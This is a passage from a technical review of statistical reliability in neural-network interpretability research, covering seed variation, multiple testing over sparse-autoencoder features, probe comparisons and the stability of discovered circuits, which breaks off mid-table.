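Researchers try to explain outcomes such as convergence time and the generalisation gap, which is the difference between a network's performance on its training examples and on new ones. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang et al., 2019) compared more than 40 measures that might explain this gap, using over 10,000 image classifiers that differed in settings such as depth, width and learning rate.

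With this many networks, chance is a minor problem. Rank correlation measures how well two orderings agree, from −1 to 1, and the best of 40 purely random measures would typically score only about 0.035 across 2,000 independent networks. The greater danger is that a measure simply tracks a setting such as depth, which may affect generalisation for other reasons. Jiang and colleagues therefore also compared networks that differed in only one setting and averaged the results. Several measures based on the size of the weights did poorly, while some based on sharpness (how much the loss rises when the weights change slightly) did well.

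In 2020, Dziugaite and colleagues objected, in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, that averages can hide failures. If a measure ranks networks perfectly in nine settings and in exactly the wrong order in a tenth, its average rank correlation is still high, at 0.8, but a theory meant to explain generalisation should not fail completely when someone changes one setting. Dziugaite and colleagues therefore looked at the worst cases as well as the average, and found that measures with good averages still failed in some settings. An analyst who selects the measure with the highest average may never notice these failures.

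### Ten seeds for each model size

For *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained 45 new language models, using nine new seeds for each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. These runs provide about 7,000 new checkpoints, and the original Pythia models bring the total to ten runs per size. Runs of the same size differ only in their seeds. Each seed changes both the starting weights and the way the training text is divided into batches, so the runs can't show which of the two causes a difference.

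Accuracy was generally consistent across seeds. On four tasks, the researchers flagged results more than two standard deviations from the average for that model size, and found only two outlying runs, seeds 3 and 4 of the largest model. If one unusual score were enough to flag a run, normal variation alone would flag about five of the 200 scores, so the rule is weak evidence by itself. But these two runs were also the only ones with sudden spikes in training loss, which makes it much more likely that they really differ from the others.

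Van der Wal and colleagues also applied the hidden Markov method of Hu and colleagues. They used five states for every model size, which was close to the best number under BIC, and predicted final accuracy from the number of visits to each state. With ten runs and four free covariates, a regression on pure noise would give an average R² of 4/9, or about 0.44.

| Parameters | Reported R² | Probability that noise does at least as well |
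|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 0.75 | 9% |
| 31 million | 0.64 | 20% |
| 70 million | 0.41 | 54% |
| 160 million | 0.03 | over 99% |
| 410 million | 0.99 | under 0.01% |

The probabilities assume normally distributed scores. The table supports the researchers' conclusion that only the map for the largest model predicts performance, although a less careful analyst might have concluded otherwise from an R² of 0.75.

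The R² of 0.99 depends almost entirely on the two outliers. In the regression results, seed 4 is 2.80 standard deviations below average and seed 3 is 0.57 below, while the other eight seeds are all between 0.29 and 0.49 above. (The paper calls these values coefficients, but there is one per run and they sum to zero, as fitted scores would.) A single yes-or-no variable that separated seed 4 from the other runs would have an R² of about 0.9. The regression therefore confirms that the failed runs passed through unusual states, but it gives almost no information about differences among the eight ordinary runs.

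The researchers also assigned the largest model's checkpoints to states using hidden Markov models fitted to smaller networks. R² was still at least 0.96 for three of the four smaller sizes, so the unusual states are not just a product of fitting the hidden Markov model to the outlying runs. R² was 0.18 for the fourth size, 14 million parameters.

The method needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to predict final accuracy reliably, which limits its use as an early warning, even though the outlying runs left the usual path long before their accuracy fell.

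### What stays the same across seeds

Models with similar average accuracy can behave differently. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between the multiple-choice answers of models trained with different seeds, on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect). Agreement rose to about 0.7 after 1,000 steps, then fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there, so models with nearly the same score often answered different questions correctly.

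Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the full probabilities that models assign to the next token. They measured the difference between two seeds by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. Using five PolyPythia seeds per size and 4,662 tokens of text, they found four phases:

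1. Until about step 16, all models give every token a similar probability.
2. From step 16 to 256, the seeds become much more alike as they learn how common each token is.
3. From step 256 to 2,000, they diverge sharply as they begin to use context.
4. After step 2,000, larger models slowly become more alike again, while the smallest end training about as different as they began.

Prediction error fell throughout, so the models kept improving even as they grew less alike in the third phase. How alike two models appear depends on the measure. Two untrained models both give nearly uniform probabilities, so the divergence between their predictions is small, but the correlation is close to zero.

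The last two phases also appeared in a different family of models, MultiBERT, whose saved checkpoints start too late to show the first two. The overall pattern is therefore supported by more than one set of runs. But five seeds is a small sample, and for the largest model it includes seed 3, one of the two outliers. Leaving out one seed at a time would show how much each one affects the results.

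The causes of the phases are less certain than their existence. Fehlauer and colleagues note that the fourth phase begins when induction heads (attention heads that continue patterns seen earlier in a text) form, and suggest that these heads may stabilise training. But the learning rate also stops rising at around step 2,000, and Fehlauer and colleagues acknowledge that the learning-rate schedule may affect their results. All PolyPythia runs follow the same schedule, so more seeds can't separate the two explanations. Training with a different schedule would show whether the timing of the phases changes too.

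Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, compared more varied models. They used Pythia and GPT-2 models and trained 18 more, with six seeds for each of three architectures. Across 1,418 checkpoints, they tried to predict the log-probability a model gives a word from three quantities: how common the word is, how often it follows the preceding few words in the training text, and how similar its meaning is to the context.

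These predictors explained up to 98 percent of the variance. That figure is the highest across many models and checkpoints, so it is not typical, but a search among noise variables could not have produced it. The researchers had a short list of predictors based on earlier work, and the data set they built has about 78,000 words for fitting alone. Three noise predictors would explain about 0.004 percent of the variance in that many independent observations.

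The models' predictions also changed in a consistent order, following the frequency of single words first, then of pairs, then of longer sequences. From step 80 onwards, the predictions of the 18 new models correlated with each other at 0.93 or higher, even between architectures. These correlations are across words at the same step, so a shared trend over training can't produce them.

The result describes what the models predict, not how they compute it. Michaelov and colleagues say there is no direct evidence so far that similarity of meaning plays a causal role in the predictions. One version of the similarity measure also has a correlation of almost 0.7 with word frequency, so an effect of similarity could partly be an effect of frequency. The researchers therefore tested whether similarity still predicts a model's behaviour once frequency and word sequences are in the regression.

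## Searching thousands of model features for a concept

Michaelov and colleagues worked with three predictors chosen from earlier research. Searches inside a model usually start from a much longer list, because an SAE trained on one layer often supplies more than 16,000 features. An analyst who wants to know which feature represents a concept, such as positive sentiment, typically takes four steps:

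1. Collect texts and label each one by whether it contains the concept.
2. Run the model on every text and record how strongly each feature activates, either at the last token or over the whole text.
3. Rank the features by their association with the label, for example by correlation or by the difference in average activation between the two groups.
4. Read the texts that activate the top few features most strongly, and name those features.

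The same procedure works for individual neurons. Suppose 16,384 features are all unrelated to the concept and to each other, and each is tested on the same 300 labelled texts. About 819 features pass at the 5 percent level by chance. The strongest correlation is about 0.24 on average, with an uncorrected p-value of about 0.00003. With 3,000 texts, the strongest correlation falls to about 0.08, but about 819 features still pass.

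Reading the texts that most activate a feature does not reveal that its correlation with the concept arose by chance. The feature may respond consistently to something real, such as legal citations, so the analyst finds a clear theme and can then imagine a connection to the concept.

### Sparse and correlated features

Real SAE features are zero most of the time. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on GPT-2 and found that even the most reliably recurring features were active on about 0.44 percent of tokens on average. At that rate, an analyst who records only the last token of each text would find such a feature active in one or two of 300 texts.

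If a feature is active in only a few texts, it is less likely to produce a false positive under an exact test, which calculates how often randomly assigned labels would give a result at least as extreme. Suppose half of the 300 texts contain the concept and a feature is active in five texts. Even if all five contain the concept, the p-value is 0.06, so the feature can't pass a 0.05 threshold. The test would also miss an equally rare feature that does track the concept.

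An ordinary correlation test can produce many false positives when features are sparse. Suppose the concept appears in three of the 300 texts, and a noise feature is active, with equal strength, in three. If they share one text, their correlation is 0.33 and the usual formula gives a p-value below 0.00000001. But chance produces at least one shared text about 3 percent of the time, so about 490 of 16,384 such features would have p-values that low. Shuffling the labels, as in the permutation test described earlier, avoids this problem because every shuffle leaves the number of active texts unchanged.

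Correlations between features make the number of false positives more variable without changing its average. If the 16,384 noise features come in groups of 100 near-copies, the average is still 819, but the standard deviation rises from 28 to about 280. Finding 1,300 features is then weak evidence that any of them is real. The strongest chance correlation with the concept falls from 0.24 to about 0.17, because there are effectively only 164 candidates.

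### Bonferroni and Benjamini–Hochberg

With Bonferroni's correction, the significance threshold for 16,384 features is 0.05/16,384, or about 0.000003, so a feature needs a correlation of about 0.27 in 300 texts to pass. Unrelated features rarely pass this test, but it also misses many real ones. A feature with a true correlation of 0.2 would pass only about 12 percent of the time, compared with 94 percent if the analyst had chosen it in advance.

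The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate (the expected share of false findings) instead of the probability of any false finding. The analyst sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank i for which

p₍ᵢ₎ ≤ i·q/m

and reports every feature up to that rank. Here q is the acceptable false discovery rate. The rule follows from a simple estimate. If all m features were noise, about m·t of them would have p-values below t. If i features actually do, the estimated share of false findings is m·t/i, and the procedure uses the most lenient cut-off that keeps this share at or below q.

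The table applies both methods to ten features, with q and the Bonferroni error rate set to 0.05.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.014 | 0.005 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.005 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.005 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 0.048 | 0.005 | 0.030 |
| 7–10 | 0.20 or more | 0.005 | 0.035–0.050 |

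Six features pass without correction, and one passes with the Bonferroni correction. Benjamini–Hochberg keeps four, because the feature at rank 4 is the last to meet its threshold. These include the feature at rank 2, even though it misses its own threshold.

The guarantee applies to the whole list. If 100 features pass at q = 0.05, about five may be false positives, and an analyst who writes up only the ten with the most striking names could easily include all five.

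Burns, Thomason and Tansey (2019) note in *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing* that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is valid for independent tests and for a large class of positively dependent ones. The Benjamini–Yekutieli version allows any dependence, but it divides every threshold by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, which is about 10.3 for 16,384 features.

Carlson (2025), in *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data*, presents a method for economists who study open-ended survey answers. It records which of about 10,000 SAE features are present in each answer and compares groups, such as treatment and control. It limits the probability of k or more false findings, where the researcher chooses k. The method has more power than Bonferroni or Benjamini–Yekutieli, which must allow for the worst case, because it resamples the data to learn how the features depend on each other. According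 to Carlson, it can test every feature with meaningful power on only a few hundred texts.

### Knockoffs

Knockoffs control the false discovery rate by giving each feature a synthetic copy to serve as its own null. The analyst creates the copies without using the labels and then proceeds as follows:

1. Generate the copies so that exchanging any feature with its copy would leave the joint distribution of all features and copies unchanged.
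2. Fit one model that predicts the label from the features and copies together.
3. For each feature, calculate W, the size of its coefficient minus the size of its copy's coefficient.
4. Find the smallest threshold t for which

(1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number of features with W ≥ t) ≤ q

and report the features with W at or above t.

If a feature adds no information about the label beyond the other features, its W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of strongly negative values therefore estimates how many of the strongly positive ones are noise. When q is 0.1, the method selects either no features or at least ten, because of the 1 in the numerator.

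In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) applied knockoffs to an SAE with 32,768 features, trained on layer 3 of the 70-million-parameter Pythia model. The task was to classify 4,096 sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. Enkhbayar kept the 512 features with the highest average activation and set q to 0.1. The method selected 129 of them, all with W of at least 0.158. By the formula, at most 11 features had W at or below −0.158.

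Enkhbayar concludes that about 25 percent of the features carry information about sentiment and 75 percent do not. The method does not support the 75 percent figure, because it limits false selections but not missed features. A feature that duplicates another can also have a W close to zero, even if it is strongly related to sentiment. Choosing the 512 most active features did not use the labels, so it does not invalidate the test, but it left 32,256 features untested.

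The selected features had an average W 5.4 times the average absolute W of the others, which Enkhbayar presents as evidence of a genuine separation. But Enkhbayar used W to select them, so some gap was inevitable. Selecting the top quarter of normally distributed noise would give a ratio of about 2. Enkhbayar also interprets strongly negative values as a sign of misleading features, although noise features should produce such values under this method.

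The main weakness is that Enkhbayar generated the copies as if the features were normally distributed, while the guarantee requires the features' correct joint distribution. SAE features are never negative and are often exactly zero. One of the top ten selections was active on only 5 percent of inputs. A normally distributed copy of such a feature is almost never zero and is often negative, so exchanging the two would visibly change the data. Enkhbayar acknowledges the normal approximation in the abstract but also claims in the paper to make no assumption of normality.

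The 10 percent rate is therefore a target, and it is unknown how closely the method meets it for SAE features. Researchers could test this by shuffling the labels and counting how often the method still selects any features. Repeating the analysis with new copies and new sentences would also help, because Enkhbayar used a single random seed and measured the classifier's accuracy (77.4 percent) only on the data used to fit it.

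### SAE probes and ordinary probes

A feature can be genuinely associated with a concept and still detect it no better than simpler tools do. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared SAE features with ordinary probes on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, using activations from Google's language model Gemma-2-9B. For each task, they ranked the SAE features by the difference in average activation between the two classes, kept the top 16 or 128, and trained a logistic regression on them. The ordinary probes were five standard methods, including logistic regression, applied directly to the activations.

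They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a probe gives a higher score to a text with the property than to one without it. With 100 test texts, an AUC of 0.9 has a standard error of about 0.03. If an analyst tests two equally good probes and reports the better score, that score will be about 0.02 too high on average if their errors are independent. Picking the best test score from many SAEs would inflate it further.

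Kantamneni and colleagues avoided this by choosing a method for each task on validation data and then measuring only that method on test data. They did this once with the five standard methods and once with SAE probes added. An SAE probe came first on validation data in 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding SAE probes slightly lowered average test performance, as one would expect if some of the 14 won by luck.

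SAE probes also gave no average improvement when training examples were scarce or one class was rare. Validation data would have been a poor guide in two other settings, one with deliberately wrong labels and one with test texts that differed from the training texts. So the researchers compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression in those settings, and it did no better.

Before this comparison, the researchers chose which SAEs to include based on average test performance across all tasks, which should favour SAE probes slightly. They also chose the layer where the standard methods worked best, which favours those methods.

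The choice of baseline mattered more. SAE probes won 2.2 percent of the time when both they and the ordinary probes used only the last token. When the researchers took each feature's maximum over the whole text but still limited the ordinary probes to the last token, SAE probes won 19.6 percent of the time. The figure fell to 8.7 percent after they added an ordinary probe that could also use the whole text. An analyst who improves only the favoured method is searching on one side of the comparison.

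### Names that do not fit

Kantamneni and colleagues also examined the single best feature for each task and found that features strongly associated with a task often had descriptions that didn't match it. One feature identified places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989, but its automatically generated description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Another, which activated on strings of numbers and mathematical notation, identified headlines from the Obama administration with an AUC of 0.782.

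Chance is unlikely to explain these results, because the best of 128 noise features would typically reach an AUC of only about 0.54 on a test set of average size (1,945 texts). Both features would remain significant after a correction for multiple testing, but the analyst could still be wrong about what they represent.

A data set can create a false link between a feature and a concept. One feature separated human from AI-written text with an AUC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. In that data set, AI-written texts were more likely to end in a full stop and human ones in a space. Another feature recognised the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the sentences into French. The label "mentions of living rooms" is therefore too broad for this feature.

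### Testing the name on new texts

Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Position* that negative results like these concern known concepts, for which an analyst can train a probe instead. In their view, SAEs are more useful for discovering concepts that nobody thought to look for. Looking for unknown concepts widens the search, which makes a separate test more important.

*Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes HypotheSAEs, a method for finding properties of texts that predict an outcome, such as how many readers click on a headline. The researchers train an SAE on embeddings of the texts (lists of numbers that represent their meaning), then use Lasso, a regression that sets most coefficients to zero, to select features that predict the outcome. A language model reads texts that activate each selected feature and proposes a name, such as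 "mentions being surprised or shocked". This name is the hypothesis, which the researchers test on texts they did not use to select features.

Testing the name instead of the feature matters because the two can disagree. Let S be the difference in the average outcome, on a scale from 0 to 1, between texts with and without a property. Movva and colleagues prove that

S(name) ≥ S(feature) − δ

δ = (1 − the lower of precision and recall) / (the lower share of texts without the concept or without the feature)

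Precision and recall measure how well the name and the feature pick out the same texts. Suppose S is 0.10 for a feature, and the feature and the named concept each occur in 10 percent of texts. If precision and recall are both 0.95, δ is about 0.06, so S for the name is at least about 0.04. If they are both 0.85, δ is 0.17, and the bound no longer shows that S for the name is above zero. The bound also applies only to true values of S, and the value measured for a selected feature is probably too high in the data used to select it.

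Across three real data sets, 45 of the 60 hypotheses from HypotheSAEs were significant, compared with at most 24 for any of the three alternative methods. If all 60 had been false, about three would have passed a 5 percent test on new texts, so chance can't explain the result. But the findings are about headlines, reviews and speeches, not about how a language model works. They are also only associations, since readers may click on headlines that mention shock because of the stories behind them.

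### Retraining the autoencoder

An analyst who claims that a model has a feature for a concept must also consider whether another SAE would contain the same feature. Paulo and Belrose (2025, *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*) trained SAEs that differed only in the seed for their starting weights. They paired the features of two SAEs one to one and compared directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner when paired by encoder direction (used to detect the feature) and by decoder direction (used to rebuild the activations), with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

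Two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with about 32,000 features each, trained on the 160-million-parameter Pythia model, shared only 42 percent of their features. Larger SAEs trained on Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model shared 30 percent. Among nine SAEs for the Pythia model, about 35 percent of a typical SAE's features appeared in none of the other eight. Features shared by more SAEs had better descriptions on average, but many unshared features also had clear meanings, so a convincing name is only weak evidence that a feature will appear in another SAE.

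Gerasimov and colleagues found more stability across 96 SAEs of 16,384 features each, trained on GPT-2. They matched features by decoder direction only, also requiring a similarity of at least 0.7. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 percent of the other SAEs. About 52 percent of features reappeared in at least 95 percent of the other SAEs, and about 10 percent reappeared in at most 5 percent. The two studies used different models and matching rules, so their figures are not directly comparable. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, although many feature descriptions still scored well.

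Some of the instability comes from how SAEs divide up the same information. For example, two SAEs can describe the same plane with different pairs of axes. Gerasimov and colleagues showed this with artificial data in which 80 features pointed in general directions and 20 lay in one plane. The 80 reappeared almost every time, and the 20 only about a quarter of the time. In GPT-2, the unstable features also occupied a similar region of activation space in every SAE. Méloux and colleagues describe this non-identifiability, which suggests that analysts should make claims about the region instead of a single feature.

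Stability also depends on how much data an SAE is trained on and how many features can be active at once. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. In one set of SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, the share of strictly matched features rose from 2 percent with 5 million tokens to 29 percent with 50 million, even though the SAEs trained on less data already reconstructed the activations nearly as well as the reference. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that about 64 percent of features were stable when 64 could be active at once, but almost none were when 256 could. It also uses statistics from a single SAE to predict which features are stable, with an AUC of 0.869, which could spare researchers some retraining.

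These results weaken one of Carlson's arguments. Carlson suggests that an analyst is unlikely to get a desired result by trying different SAEs, because features tend to be similar across models. That may be true of the stable features, but each new SAE also has features that the others lack. Searching five SAEs of 16,384 features each gives 81,920 candidates, and the correction should include all of them.

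Stability across retrained SAEs also doesn't show that a feature is related to the concept. If a stable feature correlates with the labels by chance in 300 texts, its counterpart in a second SAE will have nearly the same correlation in the same texts. Testing the feature's association with the concept requires new texts.

### Changing a feature and watching the output

Researchers who study SAE features often reply that correlation is only the first step. They can set a feature to zero, or add a multiple of its direction to the model's activations (steering), and check whether the output changes. These interventions give stronger evidence than a correlation because the researcher controls the change. The punctuation feature correlates with AI authorship, but increasing it would not necessarily make a model write more like an AI.

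Gerasimov and colleagues ran this kind of test on randomly chosen features instead of searching for a favourable case. They set groups of stable or unstable features to zero, repeating the random draw ten times for each group size. Unstable features are active less often, so they removed four times as many of them as stable ones. Removing the stable features still did much more damage to the SAE's reconstruction and the model's next-token predictions.

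Many steering experiments involve more choices. An analyst might try the top 10 features in each of 12 layers, at six strengths and on five sets of prompts. That makes 3,600 tests, of which about 180 would pass at the 5 percent level if none had a real effect. The analyst may remember only the layer and strength that changed the output as hoped. Enkhbayar similarly notes that changing 512 features without correcting for multiple tests would give about 26 false positives.

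Ghosh and colleagues measured how well suppressing the features related to a subject removed a model's knowledge of it. The results varied substantially with the type of SAE, the number of features active at once and the amount of training data, and more data did not consistently help.

The analyst also needs a suitable null hypothesis. Burns and colleagues note that almost any change to a neural network's input changes its output at least slightly, so a null hypothesis of no effect is almost always false. They tested parts of an input, such as words or regions of an image, by replacing one part with plausible alternatives and comparing the resulting outputs with the original. In a photograph of two impalas, LIME, a popular explanation method, picked the left one as important to the classifier. Replacing that one hardly changed the predicted probability of "impala", but replacing the right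 one lowered the probability sharply. Burns and colleagues calculate a p-value from many such replacements and correct for the number of parts tested. They require plausible replacements because models can behave strangely on inputs unlike their training data. For the same reason, effects that appear only at very high steering strengths deserve distrust.

For steering, a comparable null is a push of the same size in a random direction. If the analyst chose the best strength and prompts for the concept's feature, they should do the same for each random direction before comparing the effects. If the feature came from a search across layers, each random trial should include an equally wide search, or the analyst can fix the feature, layer and strength and run one test on new prompts.

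## How far a discovered circuit depends on data and settings

A circuit is the set of components and connections that produces a behaviour, and a search for one has even more candidates than a search for a feature. GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections, or edges, if researchers count the inputs to each attention head separately. Most automated methods score every edge on a sample of prompts and keep those with the strongest scores. The result is usually a single diagram. This diagram is an estimate that can change with the prompts and the analyst's settings, though it is easy to mistake for a fact about the network.

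### Scoring edges and keeping the strongest

One common test behaviour is indirect object identification. Given "When Anna and Tom left, Anna gave a book to", a language model should continue with "Tom". A popular method, edge attribution patching (EAP), looks for the edges responsible in four steps:

1. Run the model on the prompt and on an altered version in which another name replaces the second "Anna".
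2. For each edge, multiply the change in the numbers passing along it by the gradient, which measures how strongly the output responds to those numbers.
3. Average this score over all the prompts.
4. Keep the edges whose average scores are furthest from zero.

The product in the second step approximates the effect of disabling the edge, so the researcher doesn't need a separate run for each edge. The approximation is poor when the gradient changes between the two versions of the prompt. A refinement called EAP-IG (for integrated gradients) therefore averages the gradient over several points between the two versions.

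An edge's average score has a standard error, and small errors can change the circuit by moving edges across the cut-off in the last step. Suppose 20 edges are far above the cut-off and another 20 have true scores exactly at it. In any sample of prompts, each borderline edge has an even chance of being selected. Two samples then give circuits of about 30 edges each, which share the 20 clear edges and about five of the borderline ones. Together they contain about 35 different edges, so their Jaccard index (the size of the overlap divided by the size of the union) is about 25/35, or 0.71, even though the network is the same and the scores may have moved only slightly.

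### Resampling the prompts

Méloux, Peyrard and Portet (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this instability for EAP-IG. (All three also worked on the test of BERT with random weights described earlier.) They studied GPT-2 small and two versions of Meta's Llama-3.2-1B, one tuned to follow instructions. The tasks were indirect object identification, choosing a verb that agrees with its subject, and completing the end year of a period so that it comes after the start year.

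They found circuits using 100 bootstrap resamples of the original prompts, new data sets from a prompt generator, and paraphrased versions of all but the agreement prompts. The table gives the average Jaccard index between pairs of circuits for the eight combinations of model and task that they report in detail.

| Task | Model | Bootstrap | New data | Paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later year | Llama | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
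| Later year | Llama, instruction-tuned | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Indirect object | Llama | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Indirect object | Llama, instruction-tuned | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Indirect object | GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Verb agreement | Llama | 0.66 | 0.80 | – |
| Verb agreement | Llama, instruction-tuned | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |
| Verb agreement | GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
| Reported average | | 0.561 | 0.790 | 0.799 |

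Two circuits of equal size share about 72 percent of their edges at a Jaccard index of 0.561 and about 88 percent at 0.790. The nearly equal averages for new and paraphrased prompts cover different tasks. On the five combinations that have both, the average was 0.75 for new prompts and 0.80 for paraphrased ones.

Méloux and colleagues recommend routinely reporting such stability figures alongside any discovered circuit. But a stable circuit can still be a bad description of the network. With new data, the Llama circuits for verb agreement had a Jaccard index of 0.80, yet their predictions differed from the full model's on 77 percent of prompts. Similarly, when noise was injected into GPT-2, increasing it above a certain strength made the circuits more alike but less accurate.

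The errors may also be larger than they appear. The researchers measured them on the same prompts they had used to find each circuit, which is common practice but doesn't show whether the errors would be larger on new prompts.

### The gap between the bootstrap and new data

It is unclear why circuits agreed so much less under the bootstrap (0.561) than with new data (0.790). One possible reason is that the bootstrap adds variance, which could push more unimportant edges past a fixed threshold and make the circuits agree less.

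It probably explains little of the gap, though, because two resamples share the original data's error. Let σ² be the variance of an edge's score between prompts and n the number of prompts. The difference between the edge's average scores in two resamples has variance of about 2σ²/n, the same as for two new data sets of size n. This gives no reason to expect less agreement between resamples than between new data sets when a rule keeps a fixed number of edges.

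Another possible explanation is a difference between the data sets. For the indirect object and later-year tasks, the original prompts came from one source and the generator from another. On the five combinations involving these tasks, the average Jaccard index was 0.43 under the bootstrap and 0.75 with new data. For verb agreement, where the researchers describe only a generator, the averages were much closer, at 0.78 and 0.86.

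The errors on the indirect object task also suggest that the original prompts differ from the new data. For the instruction-tuned Llama model, bootstrap circuits had an average error of 69 percent, compared with 22 percent for circuits from new data. But the standard circuit, found on the original prompts without resampling, also had an error of 69 percent. The bootstrap therefore did not cause the high error, and the actual cause may also have lowered the agreement.

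Méloux and colleagues do not determine how much each explanation contributes. A direct test would be to bootstrap one of the generated data sets and compare the results with those from new data sets of the same size.

### Better scores and mixed templates

Some of the instability comes from the scoring formula. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) point out in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* that EAP-IG gives every step between the altered and original prompts the same weight, even steps in which an edge's activation barely changes. Suppose the activation rises from 0 to 0.9 in the first of two steps and to 1 in the second, and the output responds only in the second, with a gradient of 10. The output then changes by 1, but EAP-IG multiplies the total change in activation, 1, by the average gradient, 5, and gives the edge a score of 5. This would rank the edge above one that changed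 the output by 2.

Their method, CEAP, multiplies the change in each step by that step's gradient:

0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 10 = 1

A test of CEAP on four models used four sets of 1,000 prompts, drawn without replacement from about 10,000. CEAP circuits overlapped across the four sets at least as much as EAP-IG circuits, and often more.

The discovered circuit also varies with the template, or sentence pattern, of the prompts, and CEAP does not remove this variation. When Wu and colleagues searched for a circuit separately on each verb-agreement prompt in GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two groups according to template. Circuits overlapped substantially within a group but shared almost no edges across groups. Wu and colleagues found a similar dependence on templates in the other tasks and in Pythia-160M.

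An edge's average score over mixed templates depends on the mixture. If an edge matters in only one template out of ten, its average in an evenly mixed data set is a tenth of its score in that template, so it may fall below the cut-off. This need not conflict with the stable circuits that Méloux and colleagues found after paraphrasing, because they averaged scores over whole data sets, while Wu and colleagues compared single prompts.

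Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, since people can phrase a task in countless ways. This goes further than their evidence, which comes from narrow tasks in small models and mostly concerns which edges the circuits contain. They do describe one failed intervention, in which they tried to encourage plural verbs on one prompt using a circuit they had found for another, but encouraged singular verbs instead.

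### Changing the settings

Méloux and colleagues also kept the prompts fixed and tried seven configurations of the method on the instruction-tuned Llama model, changing the scoring formula and how they combined scores and disabled edges. For each task, they compared the most typical of the seven circuits, which they call the median circuit, with the other six. The lowest Jaccard index was 0.071 for the indirect object task, 0.086 for the later-year task and 0.531 for verb agreement.

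An analyst could not have used the circuits' accuracy to choose a configuration. On the later-year task, six of the seven circuits had errors of 19 or 20 percent, although they ranged from 10 to 28 edges. These differences in size explain part of the low overlap, since a circuit of 10 edges and one of 28 can have a Jaccard index of at most 10/28, or 0.36.

The researchers then varied several settings together in GPT-2 small, which gave 330 circuits for the later-year task. These circuits used only 464 of the 32,491 edges, so the method was far from random. But just 94 edges appeared in at least 30 percent of the circuits, and none appeared in more than 91.5 percent.

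These figures are inclusion frequencies like those in the earlier section on the bootstrap, but computed across settings instead of resamples. *CIRCUS* (2026) finds a circuit under many configurations and uses these frequencies to sort the edges into a core, a contingent group and noise. As *CIRCUS* acknowledges, the frequencies depend on which configurations the analyst includes, and they are not probabilities that an edge is real. If nine of ten configurations use the same flawed formula, an edge that the formula wrongly favours will look like part of the core.

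*Certified Circuits* (2026) addresses changes in the data instead. Much like stability selection, it repeats the selection under random deletions from the data and keeps a component only if its probability of selection exceeds a threshold. This guarantees that limited changes to the data set will not alter the circuit. For each of 100 image classes, 40 runs of the whole procedure with different seeds gave very similar circuits. This similarity is partly by design, because each run averages over 1,000 deletions, which leaves little randomness. The seeds change only the deletions, so this check does not show whether a new set of images would give similar circuits.

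The measure of a circuit's quality is another setting. Wu and colleagues use a score called unfaithfulness:

U = |1 − Q_circuit / Q_model|

Here Q_model is how much the full model's output changes between the original and altered prompts, and Q_circuit is the change when only the circuit is active. A perfect circuit has a U of 0. But when Q_model is close to zero, a small absolute error makes U very large. On one prompt, U was 0.267 for a circuit of 31 edges and about 80 for a larger one. An analyst who compares prompts by U could mistake a weak response in the model for a defect in the circuit.

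### Thousands of analyses of one behaviour

In a multiverse analysis, the researcher lists the defensible options for every step, runs all the combinations and reports the spread of results. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, ran a preregistered analysis of this kind on indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. Mahale asked whether two competent analysts with the same model and the same tool would describe how the model works in the same way. The question came from the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems work.

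The plan had 18,480 combinations, or specifications, with every option taken from a published implementation. One of the seven methods for scoring edges crashed, which left 15,840. In 8,279 of these, no circuit met the preregistered quality threshold. Each of the remaining 7,561 gave a circuit, which a fixed program turned into a short statement of whether the behaviour depended mainly on early, middle or late layers, and whether the circuit was sparse, moderate or distributed in size.

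If N specifications give a result and n_c of them give statement c, the probability that two of them disagree is

F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / (N(N − 1))

F was 73.2 percent. Its maximum was about 89 percent, because there were nine different statements. The most common statement, which 41.1 percent of the specifications produced, described a distributed circuit in the early layers. The second most common, at 28.5 percent, described a sparse circuit in the late layers. Even by the most lenient standard, Mahale had required at least 80 percent of specifications to agree before the description would be fit to file.

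Requiring every analyst to make the same choice at one step did not solve the problem:

| Choice made the same | Options that ran | Pairs that still disagree |
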